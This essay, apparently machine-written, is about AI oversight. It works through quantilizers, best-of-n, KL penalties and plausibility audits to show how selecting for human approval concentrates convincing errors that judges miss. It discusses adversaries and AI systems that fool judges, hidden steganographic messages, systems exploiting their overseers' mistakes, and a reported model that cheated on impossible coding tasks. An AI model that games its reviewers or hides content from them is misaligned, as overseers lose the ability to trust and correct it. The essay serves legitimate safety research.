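# Optimization against human plausibility judges: how selecting for approval produces convincing but wrong outputs

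## Imitated human behaviour, quantilizers and the people who check them

In a plausibility audit, people called plausibility judges review a sample of an automated system's outputs and flag any that seem wrong or that no sensible person would have produced. The judges usually work under a time limit, and they make mistakes, both flagging good outputs and passing bad ones. The more dangerous mistake is the missed error, in which a judge passes a wrong or harmful output. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that judges approve. If judges see forty wrong answers and approve ten, the rate is 25%.

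Audits of this kind suit systems that imitate people, because a judge already knows roughly what people do. But developers rarely want only imitation, so they add a step that selects the outputs with the best scores. That step can change which errors reach the judge.

### Copying people

An imitator is a model trained to act as people do in a given situation. In *Against mimicry*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes the simplest version, a "copycat" that predicts what its user would do and does it. Its appeal is a crude but easily understood kind of safety, since it won't plot to take over the world unless its user would. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, consider six published arguments that a very advanced imitator would put humanity at risk of extinction, and reject them all. No person has ever gained control of all humanity,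 so a good copy of a person seems unlikely to do so.

Imitation puts a ceiling on performance. In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Christiano points out that Abbeel and Ng's 2004 imitation method can never outperform the expert it learns from, and that it picks up the expert's measurable quirks along with the skill. He doesn't think the ceiling has to stay at human level, because the expert can use AI tools while giving the demonstration, but someone still has to be able to demonstrate the task. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, contrast objectives that assess actions directly, as imitation does, with objectives that assess outcomes. A designer can reward a system for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it, but nobody can demonstrate a cure for the system to imitate.

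A well-known drawback of rewarding outcomes is that the reward is never quite what the designer meant. *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) describes a program that learned to play the boat-racing game Coastrunners. It got its maximum score by going round in a small circle, hitting the same boost again and again, and never finished the race. That failure was harmless, but Marklund and colleagues prove that under certain conditions a sufficiently capable system pursuing almost any fixed outcome-based objective leads to catastrophe, while random or simple behaviour is safe.

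### Sampling from the best of what people do

A quantilizer is a compromise between copying and maximizing. Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it in a paper for a 2016 workshop, and MIRI's *New paper* announced it with a short explanation. A quantilizer samples actions from a base distribution, which assigns a probability to each action. Here the base distribution is human behaviour, or an imitator's copy of it. The quantilizer also needs a utility score for every action and a number q, the fraction of base probability it keeps. A smaller q means stronger selection.

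Suppose a manager has to lower an office's electricity bill, and an imitator has learned how often managers take each of ten actions. Each action's utility score is its predicted monthly saving in pounds.

| Action | Predicted saving (£) | Base probability | Probability after quantilizing, q = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off the ventilation | 95 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Change supplier | 80 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
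| Fit LED lamps | 70 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Turn the heating down | 55 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Ask staff to turn off lights | 40 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Put computers on sleep timers | 35 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Seal the windows | 30 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Query the last bill | 20 | 0.07 | 0 |
| Put up a poster | 10 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |

The quantilizer ranks the actions by score, then goes down the list adding up base probability until it reaches 0.2. Switching off the ventilation and changing supplier together use up 0.10. Fitting LED lamps has a base probability of 0.15, of which only 0.10 still fits, so the cut falls within that action. Carey's formal definition treats the borderline action the same way. The quantilizer discards everything below the cut, divides the remaining probabilities by 0.2 so that they add up to 1 again, and draws one action at random.

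Measured by the score, a plain imitator in this example would save about £46 a month on average, the quantilizer £76.50 and a maximizer £95. But the maximizer does this by switching off the ventilation every time, because the score includes money saved but not air quality. Managers switch it off one time in fifty, and the quantilizer one time in ten. This fivefold increase is the largest possible at q = 0.2, because a quantilizer can make an action at most 1/q times as likely as it was among managers. At q = 1 a quantilizer is a pure imitator, and as q shrinks towards zero it approaches always choosing the best-scoring action that people ever take.

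A quantilizer's safety therefore depends on the base distribution. Making a terrible action five times as likely may be tolerable if people almost never take it, but the quantilizer offers little protection if they take it fairly often. MIRI acknowledges this dependence and adds that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games and in settings where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

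Carey states the condition more exactly by splitting true performance into the explicit score and an implicit part that the designer failed to write down. The guarantee requires that the implicit part, averaged over human demonstrations, is no worse than some fixed loss k. A teacher can therefore leave something out of the instructions, but must then get it right in the demonstrations. The guarantee also requires a limit on how far the score can underrate an action. Quantilizers work well when the score only overrates actions.

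Carey then tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks (a car between two hills, a hopping robot and a pinball game), giving the systems a misleading score in each. A conventional optimizer gamed the score in all three tasks and did badly at the real goal, and the quantilizers beat it every time. Compared with a system that only imitated people, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better on the hopping robot, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse on the car and the pinball game.

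A quantilizer needs a base distribution, which nobody knows how to write down. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post on Taylor's paper, considers the natural substitute, which is to train a language model on human text and then prompt it to describe how a good person would do the task. The model might instead describe someone who only thinks of himself as good. It may also imitate people poorly where the developers have little data. Someone has to check its output for these problems, and people are the obvious candidates.

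### What the judge is looking for

Using human judges to assess imitations of human behaviour is an old idea. In Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, a judge has to decide which of two respondents is the machine. *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)* (2021), a study of human-like movement, lists later versions in video games, including a contest for bots in the shooter Unreal Tournament and another for human-like play in Mario. The method is convenient because nobody has to define human behaviour, but it relies on the judges to recognize it, and they can be mistaken.

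Something a person would do can still be incorrect or unsafe, so a check for human-like behaviour can let common human mistakes through. For example, many people believe that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. The survey *AI Deception* (2023) cites this as a misconception that language models repeat because they learned from people who hold it. The benchmark paper *TruthfulQA* (2021) calls such answers imitative falsehoods and collects questions in 38 categories designed to draw them out. It argues that larger models should produce more of these answers, because the training text makes them likely. In 2023, GPT-4 answered fewer than 60% of the benchmark's multiple-choice questions correctly.

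The knuckle answer is exactly what a person would say, so a judge checking for human-likeness should accept it. If the judge is checking for correctness instead, they should reject it, and will unless they believe it too. This makes it awkward to use people to check imitations of people, because the judge and the imitator may have learned the same mistake from the same places.

Conversely, a plausibility judge can reject sound actions because they are unusual. *Against mimicry* gives the example of a person teaching a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and otherwise the pile collapses after the second block. The robot can stack the blocks in ten seconds, or knock them over in a way that looks almost exactly like the human's failure. By many natural measures of similarity, the robot imitates the human best by failing every time. Everyone wants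 it to stack the blocks successfully, even though the human never takes ten seconds to do so. A judge who knows the human's habits and looks only for human-likeness would pass the robot's failure but not its slow success.

*Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (2022) reports 25,650 Turing-like tests over six language and vision tasks, with 1,126 human judges and 10 AI judges. How well a system passed for human was only minimally correlated with its performance on standard measures. The systems are old by now, and newer ones may be better at both. Even so, a developer who only asks judges whether outputs look human learns rather little about the quality of those outputs.

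Switching off the office ventilation is an ordinary thing for a person to do, so a judge has to consider its effect on the air to see what is wrong with it.

### Other ways of selecting for a high score

Quantilizers are mostly a theoretical proposal, but developers of language models apply the same kind of pressure by other means. The best known is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to score well on a reward learned from human ratings. As Marklund and colleagues describe the usual practice, people choose between pairs of outputs, and developers fit a neural network to predict the choices. The resulting reward model predicts human ratings and replaces the humans during training. The score in RLHF is therefore a judge's predicted approval, rather than money as in the office example. This difference will matter a good deal when another judge does the audit.

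Best-of-n is a simpler method that draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, with no retraining. A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers*, an introductory forum post, suggests it as an easier and almost equally good substitute for a quantilizer. This holds in the office example for small n. The system switches off the ventilation whenever that action is among the n draws. With n = 5, this happens 9.6% of the time, compared with 10% for the quantilizer, but with n = 100 it happens 87% of the time.

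KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a new distribution P and a base distribution Q, it is the sum, over all actions a, of P(a) × log(P(a)/Q(a)). *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the amount of evidence an onlooker would expect to get, from watching the actions, that they come from P and not from Q. In the office example, using natural logarithms, the KL divergence from the managers is 1.4 for the quantilizer and 3.9 for the maximizer. Best-of-n has a general upper limit of log(n) − (n − 1)/n, which *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) takes from earlier work. At n = 5 the limit is about 0.8.

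In RLHF, developers commonly penalize the model for KL divergence from the base model it started as. Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all the leading language models of the time worked this way. The penalty resembles quantilizing, but it restrains only the average change in the probabilities of actions, whereas a quantilizer caps the increase for every action. Under a KL penalty, a rare action can therefore become much more likely if its score is high enough to outweigh the penalty. *Renyi divergence as a secondary objective* puts both methods into one mathematical family, which runs from a limit on the average change to a limit on the largest change.

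### When the rating comes in

The role of a human verdict depends on when it is used. It can be the score that the system optimizes, as in RLHF. It can also filter actions before selection, as when a safety officer removes the ventilation option from the list and the quantilizer ranks the remaining nine. Or judges can audit a sample of the outputs after selection.

Proposals often use one rating for several of these purposes. *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)* suggests training a model to predict the judges' verdicts on human-likeness, then using its predictions to train more human-like agents, which would turn the test into a training target. In Christiano's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, an AI evaluator guesses whether a human or a machine produced each output. The proposal uses these guesses both to train the machine and to block any action that looks machine-made.

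*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a forum post of March 2025, uses some arithmetic to show how much the choice matters. Suppose developers have a list of ideas for training an AI, and only 10% of them produce an aligned model, one with the goals its designers intended. They also have a test that 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned models pass. They run the test only after training, discard any model that fails, and try another idea at random. Out of every 100 models, 9 aligned ones and 9 misaligned ones pass, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned.

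They could use the test during training, penalizing models that fail it. The post assumes that every misaligned model that fails has a close neighbour that is just as misaligned but passes. Training would then probably find that neighbour, so the chance that a passing model is aligned would stay at about 10%.

The 50% follows from the set-up, while the 10% is, by the post's own account, a guess about how training behaves. The set-up is also generous. If only 1% of models are aligned, and they are only twice as likely to pass as the others, then a model that passes even the held-back test has about a 2% chance of being aligned. One reader objected that the ideas on the list would tend to work or fail together, so trying another would help less. The basic point still seems right that a test is better evidence when nothing has been optimized to pass it.

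An audit is less safe than that standard suggests when the system was selecting for something other than the judge's approval, such as money. The score overrated switching off the ventilation because it left out air quality, and a judge with thirty seconds and a list of savings may well overlook air quality too. If the score and the judge have the same blind spot, selecting on the score also selects for what the judge will miss, even if nobody trained the system on the judge's opinion. When the score is itself a prediction of what judges approve, as in RLHF, the overlap is there from the start. A plausibility audit may therefore work well on ordinary imitated behaviour but fail on the outputs that selection favours.

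## Theory: what selection does to the errors that judges miss

A quantilizer selects only actions that its base distribution already contains, so it can make existing mistakes more common but cannot introduce new ones. The limit on that increase holds however bad the score is and whatever the judges overlook.

### The 1/q limit

D(a) is the probability of an action a in the base distribution, and Q(a) is its probability after quantilizing. Carey proves that Q(a) is never more than D(a)/q. This follows from the definition for actions below the cut, which get a probability of zero, and for actions above it, which get exactly D(a)/q. The borderline action, b, gets the remaining probability. If the actions above the cut have a total base probability of T, their probabilities after quantilizing sum to T/q, so b gets 1 − T/q. The cut falls at b because adding b brings the total base probability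 to at least q, so T + D(b) ≥ q. Dividing by q and rearranging gives 1 − T/q ≤ D(b)/q, so the bound also holds for b.

The limit also applies to any group of actions, since the probabilities of its members add up. If errors that judges would miss make up a share e of the base distribution, they make up at most e/q of the quantilizer's outputs. For example, if judges would miss an error in 1% of imitated outputs, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 produces such errors at most 10% of the time. At q = 0.01 the limit reaches 100%. Whenever q is at or below e, the quantilizer could produce only missed errors, if they had the best scores.

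The limit applies to each situation separately, so an average error rate can be misleading. Suppose an imitator answers 100 questions and makes errors that judges miss on only two of them, each half the time. Its average rate of missed errors is 1%. With q = 0.1, applying the formula to that average gives a limit of up to 10%. The quantilizer's true worst case is an average of 2%, because it may be wrong every time on those two questions but never makes a missed error on the other 98.

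Best-of-n has a similar limit of 1 − (1 − e)^n, the chance that at least one of the n draws is a missed error. When e = 1% and n = 27, the limit is 24%, compared with 27% for a quantilizer with q = 1/27.

A limit on KL divergence is much weaker. The quantilizer with q = 1/27 has a KL divergence from the base of about 3.3, using natural logarithms. The smallest KL divergence that raises missed errors from e to p is p × log(p/e) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − e)). A system constrained only by a KL limit of 3.3 could therefore raise missed errors from 1% to about 82%.

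Taylor's original guarantee is that, for any cost that is never negative, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times the expected cost of sampling from the base distribution. In MIRI's summary, a 0.1-quantilizer's expected cost is at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer's is at most 100 times. The e/q limit is the special case in which a missed error has a cost of 1 and every other output has a cost of 0.

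Taylor also shows that no other strategy with this guarantee gets a higher expected score. The guarantee covers every possible cost, including one that falls on a single action, so no action may become more than 1/q times as likely. Under that cap, a strategy maximizes its expected score by making the top-scoring actions 1/q times as likely until their probabilities sum to 1, which is what a quantilizer does.

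Each halving of q doubles both the cap and the average number of draws a developer needs to find an action above the cut. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the underlying imitator to the extent that it is more powerful. Taylor suggested targeted impact as a possible solution, which requires low impact only in some restricted domain. The post questions where the improvement would come from, since the procedure seems the same.

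### What the guarantee needs

A cap on costs doesn't yet show that quantilizing is worthwhile, because the gain in score might be smaller than the rise in cost. Carey's version of the theorem compares the two. As before, the hidden part of performance, which the score leaves out, averages no worse than −k over human demonstrations. If it is also never greater than c for any action, then, averaging over the quantilizer's actions:

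true performance ≥ score − k/q − c × (1 − q)/q

The proof subtracts c from the hidden part so that the remainder is never positive. The remainder then counts as a cost, so the 1/q limit applies to it.

In the office example, the quantilizer with q = 0.2 scored an average of £76.50 a month. Suppose the managers' actions do an average of £5 of unrecorded damage a month, and no action has hidden benefits, so c = 0. The quantilizer is then guaranteed an average of at least £51.50 a month, and a plain imitator about £41. But if an action can have up to £10 of hidden benefits, the quantilizer's guarantee drops to £11.50, while the imitator's stays at £41.

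The possibility of hidden benefits makes things worse because benefits can conceal harm in the average. Suppose the score omits a lot of good done by sealing the windows and a lot of harm done by changing supplier. The managers do both equally often, so their demonstrations look adequate overall. The quantilizer discards the window sealing and keeps the supplier change.

With no upper limit on hidden benefits, every strategy except pure imitation can do arbitrarily badly. If the harm has a limit but the benefits don't, the best guarantee comes from either pure imitation or pure maximization, never from a quantilizer in between. Carey's theorem needs an upper limit on hidden benefit, not on hidden cost as one commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* states, because the average over the demonstrations already constrains the cost.

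None of this affects the e/q limit on how often missed errors occur, but the extra score may not make up for those errors.

Carey's proof that the guarantee can't be improved uses the worst case, in which all the hidden harm falls on the action whose probability has increased by the largest factor over the base. This corresponds to an audit that fails exactly where selection concentrates. A quantilizer limits the damage by raising the probability of every action above the cut by the same factor, so that none is unusually exposed. A system that always picks one best answer has no such protection. In a large space, such as all possible paragraphs of text, any particular answer has a tiny base probability, so always choosing it multiplies that probability enormously.

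### Ten thousand answers

The worst case needn't happen. How close a real system comes to it depends on how the errors that judges miss affect the score. A small invented example illustrates this.

An imitator produces 10,000 answers. Judges rate them, recognizing every clumsy error but believing every convincing one. A developer keeps only the answers with the top rating.

| Type of answer | Before selection | With the top rating |
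|---|---|---|
| Right | 7,000 | 280 |
| Clumsily wrong | 2,900 | 0 |
| Convincingly wrong | 100 | 90 |
| Total | 10,000 | 370 |

Before selection, the judges catch 2,900 of the 3,000 errors, or 96.7%. The developer then keeps 370 of the 10,000 answers, so q = 0.037. Of these, 90 are wrong, which lowers the overall error rate from 30% to 24.3%. But the judges miss all 90, so convincing errors have risen from 1% of the answers to 24.3%, close to the ceiling of e/q = 27%.

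The outcome depends on a single ratio, R, which measures how strongly selection favours convincing errors over right answers. Here 90% of convincing errors get the top rating, but only 4% of right answers do, so R is 90/4, or 22.5. The imitator produced one convincing error for every 70 right answers. If no clumsy error survives, convincing errors make up R/(70 + R) of what the developer keeps. Selection then lowers the total error rate if R is below 30 and raises it if R is above 30.

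A ratio of 22.5 is a harsh assumption. It requires almost every convincing error to get the top rating while 96% of right answers miss it, perhaps because they are dull or heavily qualified. With R = 5, convincing errors would make up 6.7% of the selected answers, and with R = 2, only 2.8%.

### Changing the score

Suppose the judges inspect all 10,000 answers and throw out the 2,900 clumsy errors. Of the 7,100 answers left, 100 (1.4%) are wrong. The developer then picks 370 of the 7,100 by a score unrelated to convincingness, such as brevity, provided that short answers are no more likely to be wrong. At the same error rate, roughly five of the selected answers will be convincing errors, instead of 90.

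The score makes the difference, rather than the order of the steps. If the developer filtered first and then selected by the judges' top rating, the same 370 answers would remain, because none of the clumsy errors had a top rating. If the developer picked 370 answers by brevity first and held the audit afterwards, the judges would discard about 107 clumsy errors, and about 1.4% of the rest would again be wrong. Filtering first matters more when clumsy errors score well, since they would otherwise take the place of right answers.

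Filtering is a weak form of selection for approval. It keeps 71% of the answers, so q is 0.71, and convincing errors rise to 1%/0.71, or 1.4%, the most the limit allows. A second audit by the same judges would catch none of the remaining errors. The share of errors that judges catch is therefore a poor measure of how many errors they miss. In this example, that share is zero both when 1.4% of the answers are wrong and when 24.3% are.

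### Scores that are partly related to the judge's opinion

Most scores are partly related to the judge's opinion. A correlation measured over all the outputs is weak evidence about the selected ones, because selection uses only the highest scores. *Another view of quantilizers*, a forum post, gives the example of a paperclip factory. Making more paperclips usually makes a factory more useful to its owner, but one that makes an extremely large number is probably bad for the owner.

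This is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the effect depends critically on the tail of the discrepancy between the measure and the true goal, meaning how often very large discrepancies occur. Optimizing the measure is more likely to harm the goal when the tail is long.

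The 7,100 answers that pass the audit can illustrate why the tails of the score distributions matter. Assume that the scores of right answers and the scores of convincing errors each follow a bell curve. The table shows what percentage of the answers above each cutoff are convincing errors, with the cutoff measured in standard deviations above the average score of right answers.

| Cut | Errors have the same average and 1.5 times the spread | Errors average one point lower with the same spread | Errors average one point lower with 1.5 times the spread |
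|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 0 | 1.4% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 2.2% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 5.4% | 0.08% | 1.4% |
| 3 | 19.4% | 0.03% | 3.9% |

If convincing errors and right answers have the same average score but the errors' scores vary more, selection makes the errors steadily more common. If the errors score lower on average and vary equally, selection removes them, and stronger selection removes more. If they score lower on average but vary more, mild selection lowers the error rate, but strong selection raises it. In that last case, a developer who tested a cut of zero would see the error rate halve and might well decide to select harder.

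It isn't obvious which column describes a given system. The developer can learn little about the extremes from typical outputs, and a random audit sample will contain few high-scoring errors. The developer needs reliable verdicts on the top-scoring outputs, where the ordinary judge may be least reliable.

### A judge who knows something else

Suppose another judge, who looks up the facts, checks the same 370 answers, 90 of which are convincing errors. If this judge catches 60% of convincing errors, regardless of how convincing they are, selection on the first judges' rating doesn't weaken the check. The new judge finds 54 of the 90 errors. Removing them leaves 316 answers, of which 36, or 11.4%, are wrong.

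Concentrating the errors also makes fact-checking more productive. The fact-checker would find nearly fifteen convincing errors per hundred selected answers, compared with fewer than one per hundred among the original 10,000. If expert time is scarce, checking the highest-scoring outputs is a good use of it.

The fact-checker has to stay independent, though. If the developer starts selecting outputs that pass the fact-check, the remaining errors will be those it misses, for instance because the reference source is wrong too.

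So the claim that an audit fails exactly where selection concentrates is true if the score rewards the same qualities that make judges miss errors, as in the office example. It is only partly true when the score favours convincing errors weakly or only at the extreme, or when the judge has some information that the score lacks. It is false when the score is unrelated to the judge's blind spots or ranks convincing errors below right answers. In those cases, selection leaves missed errors about as common as they were among all the outputs that pass the audit, or makes them rarer.

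### Informed oversight

Independent information is hard to get when the system knows more about its output than the judge does. Christiano and Taylor both call this the informed oversight problem. An overseer has informed oversight if they can work out everything the system knows about how good its proposed action is.

Taylor, writing as jessicat, stated the problem formally in *Informed oversight* (2016). A weak agent A produces an action y, and a strong agent B, whose preferences are given by a utility function U, gives it a reward B(y). B wants A to maximize U as well as it can. Rewards achieve this if B(y) is an efficient estimate of U(y) relative to A, which roughly means that A can't tell in which direction the estimate is wrong. Otherwise A can get more reward by exploiting B's mistakes than by doing what B wants. B can make exploitable mistakes even though it is smarter than A, because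 A may have had thoughts while choosing y that B never had.

Taylor's first example is a Sudoku puzzle in which B values any partial solution that belongs to some complete one. A finds a complete solution and gives B part of it. B can solve the puzzle too, but most of B's solutions don't match A's fragment, so B can't tell whether the fragment belongs to a complete solution.

In another example, B wants pictures of cats that don't contain secret messages. A well-hidden message is undetectable, so B has to give every cat picture the same score. B then either rewards A for hiding messages or fails to reward it for leaving them out.

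The two cases differ in whether A can easily prove that its output is good, which matters for audits. A reply on Arbital's *Informed oversight* page points out that A can prove its Sudoku fragment is good by showing the rest of the solution, and B can easily reward it for doing so. A hidden message would show that the cat picture is bad, but no short demonstration can show that the picture doesn't contain one. The reply adds that realistic cases have many arguments on both sides, and the hard part is getting the system to reveal the arguments against its own output. If B rewards A for informative actions, A will choose actions because they are informative, not because they are good.

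This suggests requiring each of the 10,000 answers to include steps that a judge can check. The convincing errors would then fail wherever a right answer has a short proof and a wrong one doesn't. But the judge would also reject right answers that came without a proof, such as a sound opinion about whether a plan will work. And where an answer is good only if it lacks some hidden flaw, the steps won't show whether the flaw is there.

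Taylor also considers letting B see A's thought processes, so that B has all the information that A used. This requires B to understand something about how A thinks. A plausibility judge is in a much worse position than B, since the judge has limited time and may know less than the system.

### When someone is trying to fool the judge

So far the convincing errors have been accidents that score well. The problem is worse if somebody makes them on purpose. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides the failures of over-optimized metrics into four categories. In one of these, adversarial Goodhart, another agent with its own goals knows what the metric rewards and arranges to do well on it, so a high score no longer indicates what it used to.

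In the example, an adversary might take 500 of the 2,900 clumsy errors and rewrite them until they convince the judges. The imitator still gets 30% of its answers wrong, but the judges now flag 24% of its answers instead of 29%, so it appears to have improved. Suppose 90% of the rewritten errors get the top rating, the same share as the original convincing errors. The top-rated group then holds 280 right answers and 540 wrong ones, so 66% of its answers are wrong.

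The e/q limit gives no protection here. Missed errors now make up 6% of the base, so if the developer still keeps 3.7% of it, e/q is greater than 1. The limit depends on the base distribution staying the same after e is measured. An adversary who can change the base, for instance by planting examples in the imitator's training data, gets around the limit without changing the selection step.

An AI system could also be the adversary if it intended to get a harmful output past its judges and understood them. Ordinary training for approval requires no such intention, but it can have a similar effect because it can produce convincing errors that were not in the base.

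### Does optimization concentrate mistakes where reviewers miss them?

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute apply this reasoning to AI systems that do safety research. They consider a plan in which AI agents gradually take over the research needed to show that the next generation of AI is safe. They worry that the plan could produce compelling but badly misleading safety assessments, even if no agent attempts sabotage.

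Bowkis and colleagues consider what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. An example is deciding what an experiment on one model implies about another. Training on human feedback makes research look correct to human judges, but on these tasks, looking correct is weak evidence of being correct. They conclude that the remaining mistakes concentrate among those reviewers are least likely to catch, and that continued training could make them increasingly hard to spot.

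Given its assumptions, the 10,000-answer example supports the claim about concentration. The judges missed 3.3% of the errors before selection and all of them afterwards. But errors per hundred answers fell from 30 to about 24, so concentration alone doesn't imply more errors. The paper says only that AI research that has been through human review "could" contain more errors than the human equivalent.

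The fall in total error helps a user who takes answers straight from the system, since 24.3% of them are wrong instead of 30%. But if judges first remove every error they find, selection makes the user much worse off, because 24.3% of the selected answers are still wrong, compared with only 1.4% of unselected answers. Organizations that rely on review therefore have the most to lose from selecting for their reviewers' approval.

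Convincing errors may also do more damage, since nobody corrects them. Even for the user without an audit, selection reduces total harm only if a convincing error is less than about 1.24 times as harmful as a clumsy one. In many fields, people would eventually notice either kind. Bowkis and colleagues point to physics, where experiments forced scientists to give up the luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light. They think alignment research lacks a safe way to discover its errors. A mistaken assessment may lead to the release of a misaligned system before anyone notices.

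Training can go further than selection. Suppose it turns 2,000 of the clumsy errors into right answers and the other 900 into convincing errors. Total error falls from 30% to 10%, but judges miss all the errors that remain, so missed errors rise from 1% to 10%. The argument doesn't determine how many errors go each way. If human feedback is informative enough, almost all the clumsy errors could become right answers, which is why the paper restricts its claim to tasks where human judgement is systematically flawed.

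Human research is also selected for approval. Researchers want their papers accepted, and reviewers prefer papers that convince them, so hard-to-spot errors should already be somewhat concentrated in human research. Bowkis and colleagues accept that human research contains such errors, but argue that AI research is optimized more strongly for approval. This seems likely for a model trained directly on people's ratings, but the size of the difference is an empirical question.

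They are also concerned that AI agents make alien mistakes, which don't resemble human errors. An agent might give a file a name that reveals to the model under test what it is being tested for, which a human researcher would be unlikely to do. This concern doesn't apply well to a quantilizer over real human behaviour, which only takes actions that people take. It may apply to an imitator that has copied people badly. Judges who look for human-likeness might even catch alien mistakes more easily than ordinary ones, as long as they can see the strangeness.

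The example also considers each error separately, but a safety assessment combines many pieces of research. Suppose ten selected papers support the same conclusion, and each has a 24.3% chance of being wrong. If the errors were independent, the chance that all ten are wrong would be less than one in a million. If all ten rest on the same questionable assumption, that chance could be as high as 24.3%. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI research to have more of these shared errors because the agents share training data and the same underlying model. Selection by the same judges might add to them, since errors that the same judges miss are likely to have something in common.

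Bowkis and colleagues' evidence that training concentrates errors where reviewers miss them is weaker than their argument for it. They cite false but compelling mathematical proofs by language models, and tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time. But they say that many such errors are relatively easy to catch at present, and these examples don't show whether training moved errors towards the ones that reviewers miss. To find out, researchers need tasks with known answers and judges who don't know them. The paper suggests problems that an expert can mark but a non-expert cannot.

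## Theory: errors in the imitator and the limits of sampling

Even a judge who recognizes every bad output can approve an unsafe system, because an audit covers only a sample. The risk is greatest when the imitator is a slightly faulty copy of human behaviour. Suppose people take some harmful action one time in a million, but the imitator takes it one time in ten thousand. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 that samples from the imitator makes any action at most 100 times as likely as it is under the imitator. The harmful action could therefore make up as much as 1% of its outputs, compared with at most 0.01% if it sampled from real human behaviour.

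An audit of the imitator would probably not reveal the problem. If a judge inspects 1,000 random outputs, the chance that none contains the harmful action is (1 − 0.0001)^1000, or about 90%.

### What a clean audit proves

If a judge finds no failures in n random samples, the failure rate could still be above zero. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate p at which n samples would contain no failures only 5% of the time, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For large n, p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

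After 1,000 clean samples from the imitator, its failure rate could still be 0.3%. At q = 0.01, selection could raise that to 30%. To guarantee a rate of at most 1% after selection, the developer needs to show that the imitator fails at most 0.01% of the time, which takes about 30,000 clean samples. If the judge inspects the quantilizer's outputs instead, 300 clean samples are enough.

| q | Clean imitator outputs needed for a 1% guarantee | Clean quantilizer outputs needed |
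|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3,000 | 300 |
| 0.01 | 30,000 | 300 |
| 0.001 | 300,000 | 300 |

Sampling from the quantilizer doesn't save any computing, since 300 outputs at q = 0.01 still require about 30,000 draws. But a computer can score the draws, so people only have to read the 300 outputs.

The result holds for one value of q. If the developer later lowers q from 0.01 to 0.001, the new quantilizer samples from the top tenth of the outputs the old one sampled from, and the 1% bound becomes 10%. Raising q isn't safe either, since most outputs would then come from below the old cutoff, and nobody has checked those.

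Sampling after selection still relies on the judge's verdict. If the judge misses half of the failures among the selected outputs, 300 clean verdicts only show that the failure rate is below about 2%. If the judge misses 90% of them, the bound rises to about 10%, and if the judge misses them all, the verdicts provide no bound. The relevant miss rate is the one for selected outputs, which can be much higher than the rate for ordinary ones.

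Both kinds of audit also depend on the sampled situations resembling the ones the system will encounter later. Imitators are least reliable in unfamiliar situations, where they have little evidence of what people would do.

### Why an imitator leaves room for inhuman actions

Developers usually train an imitator to predict what people do, which means minimizing KL(people ‖ imitator). KL divergence is asymmetric, and this direction heavily penalizes an imitator that gives almost no probability to something people often do, but barely penalizes a little extra probability on something they don't do. In the opening example, the imitator's hundredfold error adds less than 0.0001 to the divergence, using natural logarithms.

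Cohen and colleagues show that small KL divergences can't be added up like distances. Suppose people never press a certain button, but the imitator presses it 0.5% of the time. KL(people ‖ imitator) is only 0.005. A system that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it, but KL(system ‖ people) is infinite because the system sometimes presses a button that people never press. Keeping a system close to an imitator therefore doesn't guarantee that it stays close to people.

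*Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026) targets the divergence in the other direction, from learner to expert, which would give the button press an infinite penalty. This is difficult with human experts because nobody knows exactly how likely they are to do something they have never done.

The problem remains even with a better statistical method. A Bayesian imitator averages the predictions of many models of the person it imitates, weighting each model by its initial plausibility and how well it has predicted the person so far. In a new situation, several models may still be plausible, and some may predict actions the person would never take. The imitator has to give those actions some probability because the evidence so far doesn't rule them out.

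### Unprecedented events

Cohen and colleagues study an idealized case called Solomonoff induction, in which the imitator considers every computable model. A model whose program is n bits long starts with a weight of 2^−n, so simpler models start with more weight.

For any model of human behaviour, there is a slightly longer program that behaves identically until some event E happens for the first time, and from then on pursues a high score on a utility function U. Until E happens, the two programs make the same predictions, so no amount of human data can favour one over the other. The switching programs therefore keep a total weight of at least 2^−Δ, where

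Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v × ξ(x)) + d

K is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies something. The target score v can be any value below the best achievable, ξ(x) is the probability the imitator gave to the history so far, and d is a small constant for the remaining code. Theorem 1 follows from this weight. When E first happens, some policy π has an expected score above v and a KL(π ‖ imitator) of at most Δ bits.

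Suppose, for illustration, that Δ is 20 bits. After E, the imitator then assigns the switching programs a total probability of at least about one in a million. An optimizer can adopt their behaviour for any length of time while adding at most 20 bits of KL divergence in total. It can also imitate people perfectly until E happens, so its whole KL allowance is still available at that point. The 20-bit limit doesn't depend on how safe the original demonstrators were.

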